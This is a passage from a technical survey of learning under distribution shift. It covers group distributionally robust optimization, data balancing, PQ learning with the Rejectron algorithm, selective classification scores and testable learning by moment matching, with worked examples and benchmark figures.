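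A Wasserstein ball also describes a change in population poorly. If everyone in group A were 40 and everyone in group B were 70, raising B's share from 10% to 50% would move 40% of the probability by 30 years, an average of 12 years. A ball large enough to include this shift would also let every patient's age change by 12 years. Duchi and colleagues point out that Wasserstein methods give no guarantee for subpopulations.

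### Robustness as a test of the model

Wen and colleagues designed a game specifically for covariate shift. The adversary's weight function is a sum of bumps centred on chosen inputs, or of indicators for groups such as men and women. The coefficients lie between 0 and a limit B, and the weights must average 1 over the training data. For a fixed model, linear programming finds the worst weights. The learner then updates the model against those weights. The problem remains convex if the loss is convex.

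They use the game mainly to test whether correcting for a shift could help at all. They compare the worst-case loss of a model from ordinary training with that of a model from robust training. A difference means that no single model is best against every allowed shift, so reweighting could help for some Q. In the two-group example with ratios up to 5, ordinary training gives a worst-case loss of 16% and robust training gives 11%. This gap arises because the model class is too small. When the class also includes the classifier that uses model 1 on A and model 2 on B, both procedures choose it, and its worst-case loss is 7%.

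In their experiments, a linear model showed such a gap when fitted to a cubic curve but not when fitted to a straight line. On real data, they found a significant gap for a linear model on two datasets, one on liver disease and one on car fuel consumption with records from three cities. The gap was no longer significant with a more flexible kernel model. Reweighting reduced the linear model's test loss on these datasets, but where the linear model already performed well, it made no significant improvement and sometimes did harm. A better model can thus be an alternative to a robust one.

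The width of the bumps determines how powerful the adversary is. With very narrow bumps, the test would indicate a need for correction on almost any real dataset, because no practical model is best at every point. If unlabelled test inputs become available, the learner can also require the weighted training data to have the same averages as those inputs, which narrows the family towards the actual Q.

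Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, reverse the roles of what is known and what is uncertain. They take Q as known, or well estimated, and let the adversary choose the labelling rule. The rule must agree with statistics measured on the training data, such as the average product of each feature and the label. For the logarithmic loss, the best response is to be as uncertain as possible on Q while matching those statistics on P. It gives each label y a probability proportional to

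exp(θ·f(x, y)/w(x)),

where f lists the chosen features, θ their coefficients and w the density ratio. Where w is large, dividing by it pulls the probabilities together. Scores that would give one of two labels a probability of 95% at w = 1 give it only 58% at w = 9. Where P has no density at all, both labels get 50%, which is a sensible answer for the gap in the earlier impossibility argument.

The learner fits θ using unweighted training statistics, which avoids the high variance of importance-weighted averages. Reweighting is the special case in which the learner assumes that the weighted statistics are accurate for Q. Without such an assumption, the method may be too cautious to be useful. If the constraints are only simple averages, the adversary can satisfy them mostly where Q is sparse, so the predictions remain vague where Q is dense. Richer features limit this problem. *Robust Covariate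 Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* extends the approach beyond logarithmic loss.

### Mixtures of known groups

In group DRO, the learner defines groups in advance and trains for the worst mixture of them. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the group risks, so no mixture has a higher risk than the worst single group. Training therefore minimizes the largest group risk, which favours model 2 in the two-group example.

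*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) derives this problem from a different kind of family, defined by distances between data points. If the groups are of equal size and the distances are chosen suitably, the family at radius zero contains only the distributions of the groups themselves.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies this approach to medicine, grouping patients by the combination of tests their doctors ordered. The proportions of these groups change as clinical practice changes. Because a patient's record shows which tests were done, the input determines the group, so a change in the proportions is a covariate shift in the strict sense.

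The standard experiments come from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They chose tasks in which a convenient clue usually, but not always, predicts the label:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 appear on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 pictures of celebrities, and the task is to recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 show blond men.
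- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions, but 1,521 pairs contain one and are implications.

Each combination of label and clue forms a group. Group labels are available only during training. A change in the proportions of these groups is a covariate shift only to the extent that the image or text determines the label.

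Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. For convex losses, the gap between the algorithm's worst-case risk and the lowest achievable one shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group for image networks on the first two datasets and for the language model BERT on the third.

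| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Standard training runs until the network fits nearly every training example. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the adversary has no high-loss group to emphasize, and group DRO improves clearly on ERM only for Waterbirds. The network still fails on new data from the rare groups. If training stops early, the network can't fit every group this closely, and group DRO protects the rare groups that ERM would fit poorly. A penalty on large parameters, up to 10,000 times its usual strength, had a similar effect on the image tasks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026)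 also warns that a low training loss on minority groups does not guarantee accuracy on them at test time.

Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n_g to the loss of each group with n_g examples, because small groups are easier to overfit. With a strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Balancing as a rival

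A simpler approach is to sample all groups equally often. For convex losses and suitable families, the robust model is among the minimizers of the expected loss under some fixed distribution in the family, so training with the right weights could in principle replace solving the game. Finding those weights is as hard as solving the game, and for non-convex losses they may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example where the robust model has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and no weighting achieves a worst-case loss below 1.0. In their experiments, equal sampling came within 3.4 points of group DRO on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, but trailed by 12.9 on MultiNLI.

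Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with 50 random combinations of settings per method and added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, a set of toxic and harmless online comments. They balanced the groups either by sampling or by discarding examples until every group was the size of the smallest.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
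|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Balanced by sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Balanced by discarding | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Outside MultiNLI, discarding data did slightly better on average than group DRO (82.2% against 81.3%), even though it leaves only 224 of the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds. ERM also did far better than in the earlier study, where its best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7%, so some of the apparent benefit of robust training may have come from differences in how thoroughly each team tuned its baseline.

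Discarding data also depends less on regularization. Under weak regularization it lost 1.5 points on average, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for balanced sampling. As with importance weights, changing how often a network sees an example can have little effect if the network fits every example anyway, whereas removing the example prevents the network from fitting it. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because few of its sentences contain the misleading words, so balancing discards a lot of useful data to remove a weak clue, while group DRO can adjust its weights more gently.

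Group labels mattered more for choosing the model than for training it. All the methods relied on these labels in the validation data, and choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

Group labels may be sensitive. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) studies the same worst-group objective when training must protect data privacy.

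### Choosing the radius

The radius is an assumption about Q, so data from P cannot show that it is right. In the two-group example, model 1 does better in the worst case over the input-only family for ratios up to about 3.1, and model 2 does better above that. Model 2 is therefore the better choice, despite its 5.4 points of extra training error, unless group B is expected to stay below 31% of patients.

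With a density-ratio family, the user has to decide how small a subpopulation to protect. Setting α = 0.1 covers group B on its own. For group families, Hu and colleagues propose estimating both terms of the Pearson formula by cross-validation and raising the radius until the loss in ordinary accuracy is no longer worth the reduced sensitivity. The user still has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and the loss can be large. On the letters dataset, with 26 letters merged into two classes and the letters as hidden subcategories, robust training cut the worst-case error from 52.1% to 43.0% but raised the ordinary error from 17.5% to 34.2%.

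Some methods use a radius that shrinks like 1/n. The added term in the Pearson formula then shrinks like 1/√n, as sampling error does, so it protects against an unrepresentative training sample but gives less and less protection against a different Q as n grows. Robust prediction sets require the same choice of radius.

Choosing a moderately wrong radius may do little harm. Duchi and colleagues trained with α = 0.3 on simulated data where the minority made up 15%, then measured the loss on worst-case subpopulations of various sizes. The input-only method's loss stayed within 1.2 times that of a model built with knowledge of the groups. Supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that group DRO can also tolerate imperfectly defined groups.

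The guarantee weakens if Q lies outside the family. The test risk is then at most the worst case within the family plus the total variation distance from Q to the nearest member. In the two-group example, allowing ratios up to 5 gives model 2 a worst-case error of 11%. The actual Q has 90% of its inputs in group B, 40 points more than the family allows, so the bound rises to 51%. Model 2's true error is 11.8%, just above the worst case within the family, but only because its error rates on the two groups are so close. Model 1 would have had a worst-case error of 16% within the family and a true error of 27.2%.

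The test distribution can also fall outside the family when the distribution within a group changes. Suppose group B at a new hospital consists mainly of very old patients, on whom model 2 errs 25% of the time. Group DRO's guarantee of at most 12% error covers any mix of the groups A and B it trained on, but not this new B. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) addresses this by treating each group's distribution as uncertain too, though this adds another radius to choose.

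## Abstaining on individual inputs when the test distribution is arbitrary

Worst-case training protects a learner only against shifts specified in advance. A selective classifier doesn't need the shifts to be specified, because it can abstain on any input whose label the training data don't determine.

Chow applied abstention to character recognition in 1957, but nearly all later work assumed that the training distribution P and the test distribution Q are the same. In 1988, Rivest and Sloan sought classifiers that never err and seldom abstain. Kivinen showed two years later that learning such classifiers can take exponentially many examples, even for rectangles under a uniform distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues allow a few errors so that Q can be arbitrary.

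### The definition of PQ learning

A selective classifier consists of a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it answers. Let rej_P be its rejection rate on P, and err_Q the share of inputs from Q that it answers wrongly. A PQ learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. For all distributions P and Q and every true rule in the concept class, it must achieve

rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε

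with probability at least 1 − δ.

It may seem odd to count rejections under P when users will meet inputs from Q. But no learner could promise few rejections under Q, which may consist entirely of inputs that P never produces. The rejection rate under P measures how often the learner abstains on the kind of input it was trained on, where it should usually be able to answer. It also leads to a limit for Q:

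rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance. To see why, draw an input from P and then change it with probability TV(P, Q), in such a way that the result follows Q. If the classifier rejects the result, either it would have rejected the original input too or the input has changed.

This limit can be very loose. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on 100 equally common species of mushroom and tested on ten, nine of them familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, so the formula allows 91% of test inputs to be rejected even if rej_P is zero. But a classifier that rejects nothing under P can reject only the new species, which makes up 10% of Q. A second inequality covers such cases. Rejected inputs with a density ratio of at most M make up at most M·rej_P of Q. In the two-group example, where no ratio exceeds 9, a rejection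 rate of 1% under P means at most 9% under Q, compared with 81% from the first formula.

The error err_Q measures wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, including the rejected ones. If a classifier answers on only 10% of inputs from Q and err_Q is 5%, half of its answers are wrong. A small err_Q therefore means reliable answers only when the classifier answers often.

A PQ learner can also guarantee accuracy on P if it is run on a test batch drawn half from P and half from Q, with a bound of ε/2 on rej_P plus its error on the mixture. The error on the mixture is the average of err_P and err_Q, so rej_P + err_P + err_Q is at most ε.

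### Intervals on a line

Learning an unknown interval is an example of why a learner needs both abstention and unlabelled test inputs. Inputs inside the interval have label 1, and all others have label 0.

Suppose first that the training data contain some 1s. Every input between the leftmost and rightmost 1s must be labeled 1, and every input beyond the nearest 0 on either side must be labeled 0. Only two stretches remain uncertain, one at each end of the interval. A learner that abstains on both makes no errors under any Q. It also abstains on few inputs from P, because no training input landed in either stretch.

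Now suppose that all 1,000 training inputs have the label 0. The true interval could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between and around them. To rule out every error, the learner would have to reject all the gaps, which make up almost the whole line. If it answers 0 in most gaps, the true interval may lie in one of those gaps and Q may fall entirely inside it, so that every answer is wrong. Abstention alone does not help, because the learner cannot tell in advance which gap to reject.

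With 1,000 unlabelled test inputs, the learner can reject every gap that contains more than 30 of them and answer 0 elsewhere. The true interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most 30 errors on the batch, or 3%. At most 32 gaps can contain more than 30 test inputs. An average gap holds about a thousandth of P, so a learner that rejects 32 gaps abstains on about 3% of P, or about 14% if the test inputs are concentrated in the 32 widest gaps.

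More generally, with n training inputs, n test inputs and a limit of k test inputs per gap, the error on the test batch is at most k/n. At most n/k gaps exceed the limit, and together they hold about 1/k of P's probability mass if they are of average size. Both k/n and 1/k equal 1/√n when k = √n.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension. It takes the labelled training examples, the unlabelled test inputs, a tolerance ε and a weight Λ that defaults to n + 1.

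1. Fit h to the training examples by ERM, and let S contain every input.
2. Search the class for the classifier c with the highest score. The score is the share of test inputs that lie in S and on which c and h disagree, minus Λ times the share of training inputs on which they disagree.
3. If the highest score is at most ε, stop and return h with the current S.
4. Otherwise, remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

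If c disagrees with h on even one training input, the score drops by (n + 1)/n, more than all the test inputs together can add. So c always agrees with h on the whole training sample. Since c fits the training data as well as h but labels many test inputs differently, the learner has no evidence for preferring h on those inputs.

In the interval example with no 1s, suppose h answers 0 everywhere. The best c is then an interval covering the test inputs in whichever gap between training inputs has the most. Rejectron rejects the test inputs in such gaps, one gap at a time, until no remaining gap contains more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. In the earlier impossibility argument, where the rules f and g differ on 80% of Q, Rejectron might fit f. It would then find g, or another rule that differs from f on many of the test inputs, and start rejecting.

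ERM can carry out the search in step 2. The learner builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training input, each with h's label, and one copy of each test input still in S, with the opposite of h's label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the c with the highest score. Each round of removal takes out more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so with ε = 4.5% there are at most 22 such rounds. Rejectron is therefore efficient whenever ERM is, but ERM is intractable for many classes. Other algorithms avoid ERM by assuming a particular training distribution.

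### Why the two bounds hold

The error bound relies on the true rule f being in the class.

1. Both f and h fit every training example, so f incurs no penalty as a candidate for c.
2. The score of f is therefore the share of test inputs in S that h gets wrong.
3. When the algorithm stops, no candidate scores above ε. So h gives wrong answers on at most a share ε of the test batch.

This conclusion holds with certainty for any batch of test inputs. For new inputs from Q, the limit rises to 2ε and holds with high probability, by a sampling argument.

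The rejection bound holds because the rejected region contains no training inputs and has a simple form. Every training input stays in S because each c agrees with h on all of them. A complicated enough region could avoid the training inputs and still have high probability under P, but the rejected region depends only on h and at most 1/ε other classifiers. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most (2n)^d ways, so there are at most (2n)^(d(1 + 1/ε)) ways to divide them into accepted and rejected inputs. The standard PAC learning argument then shows that every such region containing no training inputs has probability at most about d/(nε) under P, up to a logarithmic factor.

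A larger tolerance means more errors but fewer rounds and a simpler rejected region. The two limits balance when ε is about √(d/n). The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron achieves err_Q ≤ 2ε\* and rej_P ≤ ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals, which have d = 2, and δ = 0.01, the formula gives the following guarantees.

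| Inputs of each kind | Error on Q, at most | Rejection on P, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 1.5% |

The user can also accept a higher limit on errors in exchange for a lower limit on rejections, or the reverse. For example, with 100,000 training inputs and 100,000 test inputs, setting ε = 0.1 raises the error limit to 20% and lowers the rejection limit to 1.4%.

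A learner that knew the density ratio w could reach the rate √(d/n) more directly, by rejecting every input with w(x) > 1/ε. On those inputs P is less than ε times Q, so their probability under P is below ε. On the rest, Q is at most 1/ε times P, so the test error is at most the training risk divided by ε. Since ERM achieves a training risk of about d/n, the two bounds sum to about ε + d/(nε), which is smallest near ε = √(d/n). Rejectron achieves the same rate without w, which a learner cannot estimate in general. With fewer than about √|X| samples from a set X of possible inputs, a learner cannot even tell whether P and Q are identical or have no inputs in common.

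### A limit for every learner

When Q = P, the error of ordinary learning shrinks like d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that √(d/n) is the best possible rate for PQ learning, up to logarithmic factors.

The construction uses whole numbers as inputs and a class of rules that each assign the label 1 to exactly d of them. Suppose d = 2 and n = 100,000. P is uniform over the numbers from 1 to 800,000, Q is uniform over the first 1,265, and both numbers labeled 1 are among those 1,265. The training sample misses about 88% of the 1,265 numbers.

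Suppose the learner also misses both of the 1s. If it rejects all the numbers it has not seen, it abstains on about 0.14% of P. If it labels them all 0, it gets two numbers wrong, which together make up about 0.16% of Q. If it labels them all 1, it is wrong on most of Q. It has no information that would justify treating some unseen numbers differently from others. More unlabelled test inputs would not help, since the learner already knows Q.

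The theorem limits Rejectron's total of errors and rejections to 13.4% at this sample size, almost a hundred times the total in the example. The upper and lower bounds shrink at the same rate as n grows, but they leave a wide range for the total's actual size.

A second lower bound applies when an adversary chooses the test batch. To keep the total below ε, the learner then needs at least on the order of d/ε² labelled training examples and as many unlabelled test inputs. A larger training sample therefore cannot make up for a test batch that is too small.

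### When no classifier fits perfectly

The proof of the error bound fails if the class does not contain the true rule, because no candidate is then guaranteed to disagree with h where h is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues assume instead that some classifier in the class has an error rate of at most η on both the training and test distributions, and that the learner knows η. They show that no learner can then guarantee that its error and rejection rates sum to less than √(η/8).

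For η = 1%, the example has 14 special inputs, each with a probability of 0.5% under P and 1/14 under Q. Every training label is 0, but at test time one of the 14, chosen at random, has the label 1. The classifier that singles out this input makes no test errors and has a training error of only 0.5%, but the learner cannot identify it. If the learner rejects all 14, it abstains on 7% of inputs from P, and if it labels them all 0, its error on Q is 7.1%. Strictly, the example goes beyond covariate shift, because the label of one input changes.

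Rejectron needs a smaller weight Λ when no classifier in the class is perfect, since a useful alternative to h may then disagree with h on some training inputs. With η = 1% and a large sample, Λ is about 3.5 instead of n + 1. Even with unlimited data, the theorem guarantees only that the error on Q is at most about 30% and the rejection rate on P is at most about 57%. PQ guarantees are therefore most useful for tasks where some classifier in the class is almost perfect.

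Random label noise is less of an obstacle in principle. If each training label is wrong with some probability below one half, the learner can use a second, larger sample to find a classifier that corrects the labels, then run Rejectron on the corrected data. But the second sample's size must grow like d·n²/δ². For d = 2, n = 10,000, δ = 1% and noise of up to 10%, that is about 3 trillion examples, ignoring constants.

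### An adversary who sees the classifier

The error bound makes no assumption about where the test inputs come from, so it also covers inputs that someone chose in order to cause mistakes. Much research on adversarial examples assumes changes too small for people to notice, but Yuan and colleagues found in 2019 that people who spread explicit images online evade detectors with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle over the picture.

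Goldwasser and colleagues model such an attack in four steps.

1. The learner fits h to n labelled examples from P.
2. Nature draws a batch of n honest test inputs from P.
3. The adversary, who knows the training data, the true rule, h and the learner's code, replaces as many of these inputs as it likes with anything it likes.
4. The learner sees the altered batch, without labels, and chooses S.

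With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron errs on at most a fraction ε\* of the altered batch and would reject at most a fraction ε\* of the honest one, where now ε\* = √(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n. For d = 2, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, both limits are 2.7%. The rejection limit also covers false alarms, which are inputs that the adversary left alone but Rejectron rejects. The limits of 9.0% and 4.5% above are higher because they also cover future inputs, not just the batch at hand.

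The learner must see the test batch before fixing S. Otherwise, the adversary could search for one input that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, then submit it n times. This attack fails against Rejectron because the copies form a large group of test inputs on which the true rule disagrees with h.

### Rejecting without labels

An unsupervised variant, URejectron, chooses S from unlabelled training and test inputs alone. In each round, it searches for two classifiers in the class that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and rejects the inputs where they disagree. It has the same bounds as Rejectron for the given test batch. Because URejectron uses no labels, S works with any classifier in the class that fits the training data, and the method extends to tasks with more than two labels.

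Comparing pairs of classifiers can reveal differences between test and training inputs that training a single classifier from the class to separate them would miss. For example, a dense cluster of test inputs may lie between two training inputs. No single threshold classifier separates the cluster from the training data on both sides, but two thresholds, one at each edge, disagree on exactly that cluster.

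However, URejectron may reject inputs whose labels are certain. For example, if the inputs labeled 1 form an interval that includes training inputs at 2 and 3, then a test input at 2.5 must also have the label 1. Rejectron classifies 2.5 because every interval that fits the labels contains it. URejectron ignores the labels, so it may reject 2.5 after finding one interval that contains it and another that doesn't, neither of which contains a training input. URejectron also needs a stronger form of ERM that can search over pairs of classifiers.

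### An experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the approach on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. They trained on 7,000 lowercase examples of each of eight letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t). They built two test sets of 48,000 images, each half made up of new lowercase letters. In the natural set, the other half were capitals of the same eight letters. In the adversarial set, the other half came from one image of each letter that a trained classifier got wrong. They made 3,000 copies of each of these images, slightly changing a single pixel each time.

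The experiments used a one-round version of URejectron instead of the full algorithm. This version trains a second classifier to distinguish test images from training images and rejects images that look too much like test images. Varying the cut-off produces a curve of rejection rate on P against error among the accepted images from Q. The experiments produced these curves for a random forest and a small neural network, which had ordinary error rates of 3.6% and 1.3%. On both test sets, a suitable cut-off kept the rejection rate and the error low, and most of the rejected images were capital letters or adversarial copies.

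For comparison they trained SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from training data alone.

| Images | SelectiveNet rejects | SelectiveNet's error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, as in training | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half repeated mistakes | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet worked well on the capitals, rejecting almost nothing else beyond its usual rate. It failed on the repeated mistakes because it processes each image separately, so if it accepts one, it also accepts the near copies. The paper does not define the denominator of the 76.78%. The denominator cannot be all accepted images in the mixed set, because the repeated mistakes make up at most about 66% of those.

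The experiment supports using unlabelled test inputs, but it does not test the theorem, which covers the version with many rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) adds a similar experiment in which a classifier is trained to tell even digits from odd ones using only 0 to 5 and is then tested on all ten digits.

### What the guarantee requires

Rejectron needs a whole batch of test inputs, so it can only help in hindsight when decisions cannot wait. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this can still be useful, because a cluster of unusual lung scans could reveal a new disease after the first diagnoses.

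The labelling rule must also stay the same between training and testing. The paper treats this as reasonable for detecting illegal images, because U.S. law defines such images by their content. If the law changed in between, the new rule might not fit the old labels, in which case those labels would not lead the algorithm to it.

Rejections may also fall mainly on one group of people. If group B makes up 1% of the training population and 90% of the test population, a classifier could reject everyone in group B with a rejection rate of only 1% under P, and most test subjects would get no answer. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases, citing classifiers that infer gender from photographs of faces. Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that commercial systems of this kind were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because their training data showed mostly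 lighter skin. It would be better to collect a more diverse training sample, even at greater expense, or not to use machine learning for the task, but an option to abstain could give designers an excuse to do neither.

### Selection scores that need no test batch

Most practical selective classifiers compute a confidence score for each input and abstain when it falls below a threshold. They can answer immediately, but they have no guarantee for arbitrary Q. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the form of the best score from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right about an input and that it is wrong. Let p_c and p_w be the densities of the inputs that it gets right and wrong. Abstaining when p_c(x)/p_w(x) falls below a threshold accepts the fewest wrong answers of any rule that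 rejects the same share of correct answers.

A common score is the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any label. It ranks inputs in the same order as the ideal ratio if those probabilities are accurate, but in neural networks they often aren't. Another score is the margin between the classifier's two highest raw outputs. Heng and Soh add scores based on distance. One of them, Δ-KNN, measures whether an input's internal features in the network are closer to those of training examples the classifier got right or those it got wrong.

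The experiments tested the scores on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and on variants that include sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images. The classifiers were CLIP, which matches pictures to text descriptions, and EVA, which learned from labelled images. The table gives the error among accepted images, averaged over all acceptance levels and test sets.

| Score | CLIP, seven test sets | EVA, four test sets |
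|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 9.8% | 5.6% |
| Δ-KNN | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Margin | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Δ-KNN and margin combined | 5.0% | 4.0% |

The gains were much smaller on shifted Amazon reviews, where the best combination lowered the average error from 13.9% to 13.6%.

The optimality results depend on assumptions, such as accurate probabilities or, for Δ-KNN, unlimited examples. The ideal ratio is also defined for the inputs the classifier receives in use, but the distance scores estimate it from training examples, so the two ratios may differ under a shift. Because each input is scored separately, an adversary could still repeatedly submit one input that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, as in the letters experiment.

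### Stopping partway through a task

In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. *Learning When to Stop* extends PQ learning to this setting, where one wrong action can lead to situations the learner has never seen. The learner sees the situations the expert went through in both the training and test environments, but sees the expert's actions only in the training environment. For example, a self-driving car might learn from vehicles that record every steering command in one city and from dashcam footage without steering commands in another.

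The learner returns a policy, which chooses an action in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. The policy must rarely stop in the training environment. In the test environment, its loss before it stops must be close to the expert's over the same period.

Running Rejectron separately at each of a task's H steps would make the required number of demonstrations grow like H². SeqRejectron, the paper's algorithm, avoids this growth by evaluating whole runs.

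1. Keep every policy that matches the expert's actions in all the training demonstrations, and choose one of them to act.
2. Use the test recordings to select a small set of the others as validators.
3. Follow the chosen policy while every validator agrees with it, and stop at the first disagreement.

A few validators are enough because policies drawn at random from the same pool are equally likely to be strictly the first to disagree with the chosen policy. With 19 validators and one challenger, the challenger therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being strictly first on a given run. A theorem from game theory then implies that there is a way of drawing validators that keeps this chance, averaged over the test recordings, to at most 1 in 20 for every policy in the pool, including the expert's own. The number of validators needed depends on the error the user will tolerate, not on the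 length of the task.

For N candidate policies and a fixed limit on the total cost of a run, the number of demonstrations needed grows like ln N/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This matches the rate of PQ learning for single decisions. If the expert chooses some actions at random, the number of labelled examples must grow at least like 1/ε³, even for one decision. For ε = 1%, that means on the order of a million examples instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants. There is again a square-root penalty if no candidate policy matches the expert exactly. When the best candidate departs from the expert on 1% of runs in each environment, the guaranteed error bound cannot fall below the order of 10%.

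The paper includes an experiment in a simulated lunar lander. The learner had 30 demonstrations without wind and 30 recordings of the expert landing in wind after a stronger initial push. The recordings did not include the expert's actions. Three validators monitored each flight, and the learner handed control to the expert once its accumulated disagreement with any of them passed a threshold. Over 20 trials, as the threshold rose, the share of flights with a handover quickly fell close to zero without wind but fell much more gradually in wind. When the threshold was too high, the learner kept control in the wind and its costs rose towards those of a learner that never hands over. The validators came from a heuristic search rather than the procedure in the proofs, so the theoretical bounds do not cover these results.

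## Efficient algorithms when the training distribution is known

Rejectron is only as fast as ERM, which is intractable for many classes when P can be anything. A compromise is to assume that P is one particular distribution and leave Q arbitrary. One reason to restrict P rather than Q is that developers often have some control over their training data but little over the inputs users send. The usual choices for P are the standard Gaussian and the uniform distribution on the hypercube, the set of all strings of k features, each +1 or −1.

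Even when a learner knows P, testing whether Q equals P takes about as many samples as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is about a million billion for 100 yes-or-no features. An efficient learner can instead check only the aspects of Q that affect the classifiers in its class.

TDS learning, the model of Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, makes this precise. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and returns a classifier h. Two conditions must each hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

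- Soundness: if the learner accepts, then R_Q(h) ≤ ε, whatever Q is.
- Completeness: if Q = P, the learner accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects, but it doesn't limit rejection when Q differs even slightly from P. The guarantee is therefore weaker than that of PQ learning, where the learner must reject inputs individually.

### Moment matching

A moment is the average of a product of features, such as x₁, x₁x₂ or x₁⁴, and its degree is the number of factors. Under the standard Gaussian, these three moments are 0, 0 and 3. The main parameter of Klivans and colleagues' general algorithm is a degree ℓ.

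1. Estimate all moments of Q up to degree 2ℓ from the test inputs.
2. Reject if any of them differs noticeably from the same moment of P.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p of degree ℓ to the training labels, written as +1 and −1, by least squares.
4. Accept, and predict the sign of p(x).

A distribution can pass this test without being close to P. Suppose P is uniform over strings of 100 signs and Q is uniform over those with an even number of minus signs. Half of the strings have probability zero under Q, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 0.5. Yet P and Q have the same moments up to degree 99, so the algorithm accepts Q, and for suitable classes its predictions are accurate.

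The suitable classes are those whose rules have sandwiching polynomials. For a rule f, these are two polynomials p_down and p_up of degree at most ℓ such that p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x and the average squared gap τ = E_P[(p_up − p_down)²] is small.

Decision trees on the hypercube are a simple example. A tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf with a label. The label can be written as a polynomial whose degree is the largest number of tests on any path. If a tree with 1,000 leaves has paths that are too long, the analysis of the learner can cut them off after 20 tests. An input drawn from P reaches any given cut with probability 2⁻²⁰, and there are fewer than 1,000 cuts, so fewer than 0.1% of inputs reach a cut. Labeling every cut +1 gives p_up, and labeling every cut −1 gives p_down. The two differ by 2 on inputs that reach a cut and agree on all others,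 so τ is below 0.004.

Here is a short proof that the error carries over to Q. We ignore sampling error and assume that f is the true rule on both distributions.

1. The polynomial p_down was available to the least-squares fit, so p fits at least as well. Both have an average squared distance from f of at most τ under P.
2. The average of (p − p_down)² under P is therefore at most 4τ.
3. The square of a difference between two polynomials of degree ℓ is itself a polynomial, of degree at most 2ℓ. Its average depends only on moments up to that degree, which Q shares with P. So the averages of (p − p_down)² and (p_up − p_down)² are the same under Q.
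4. At every input, f is no further from p_down than p_up is. The average of (p − f)² under Q is therefore at most 2 × 4τ + 2τ = 10τ.
5. The sign of p is wrong only where p and f differ by at least 1, so the test error is at most 10τ.

For the tree with 1,000 leaves, this gives a test error below 4%. The fourth step would fail if the sandwich held only for typical inputs from P, because Q could concentrate on the exceptions.

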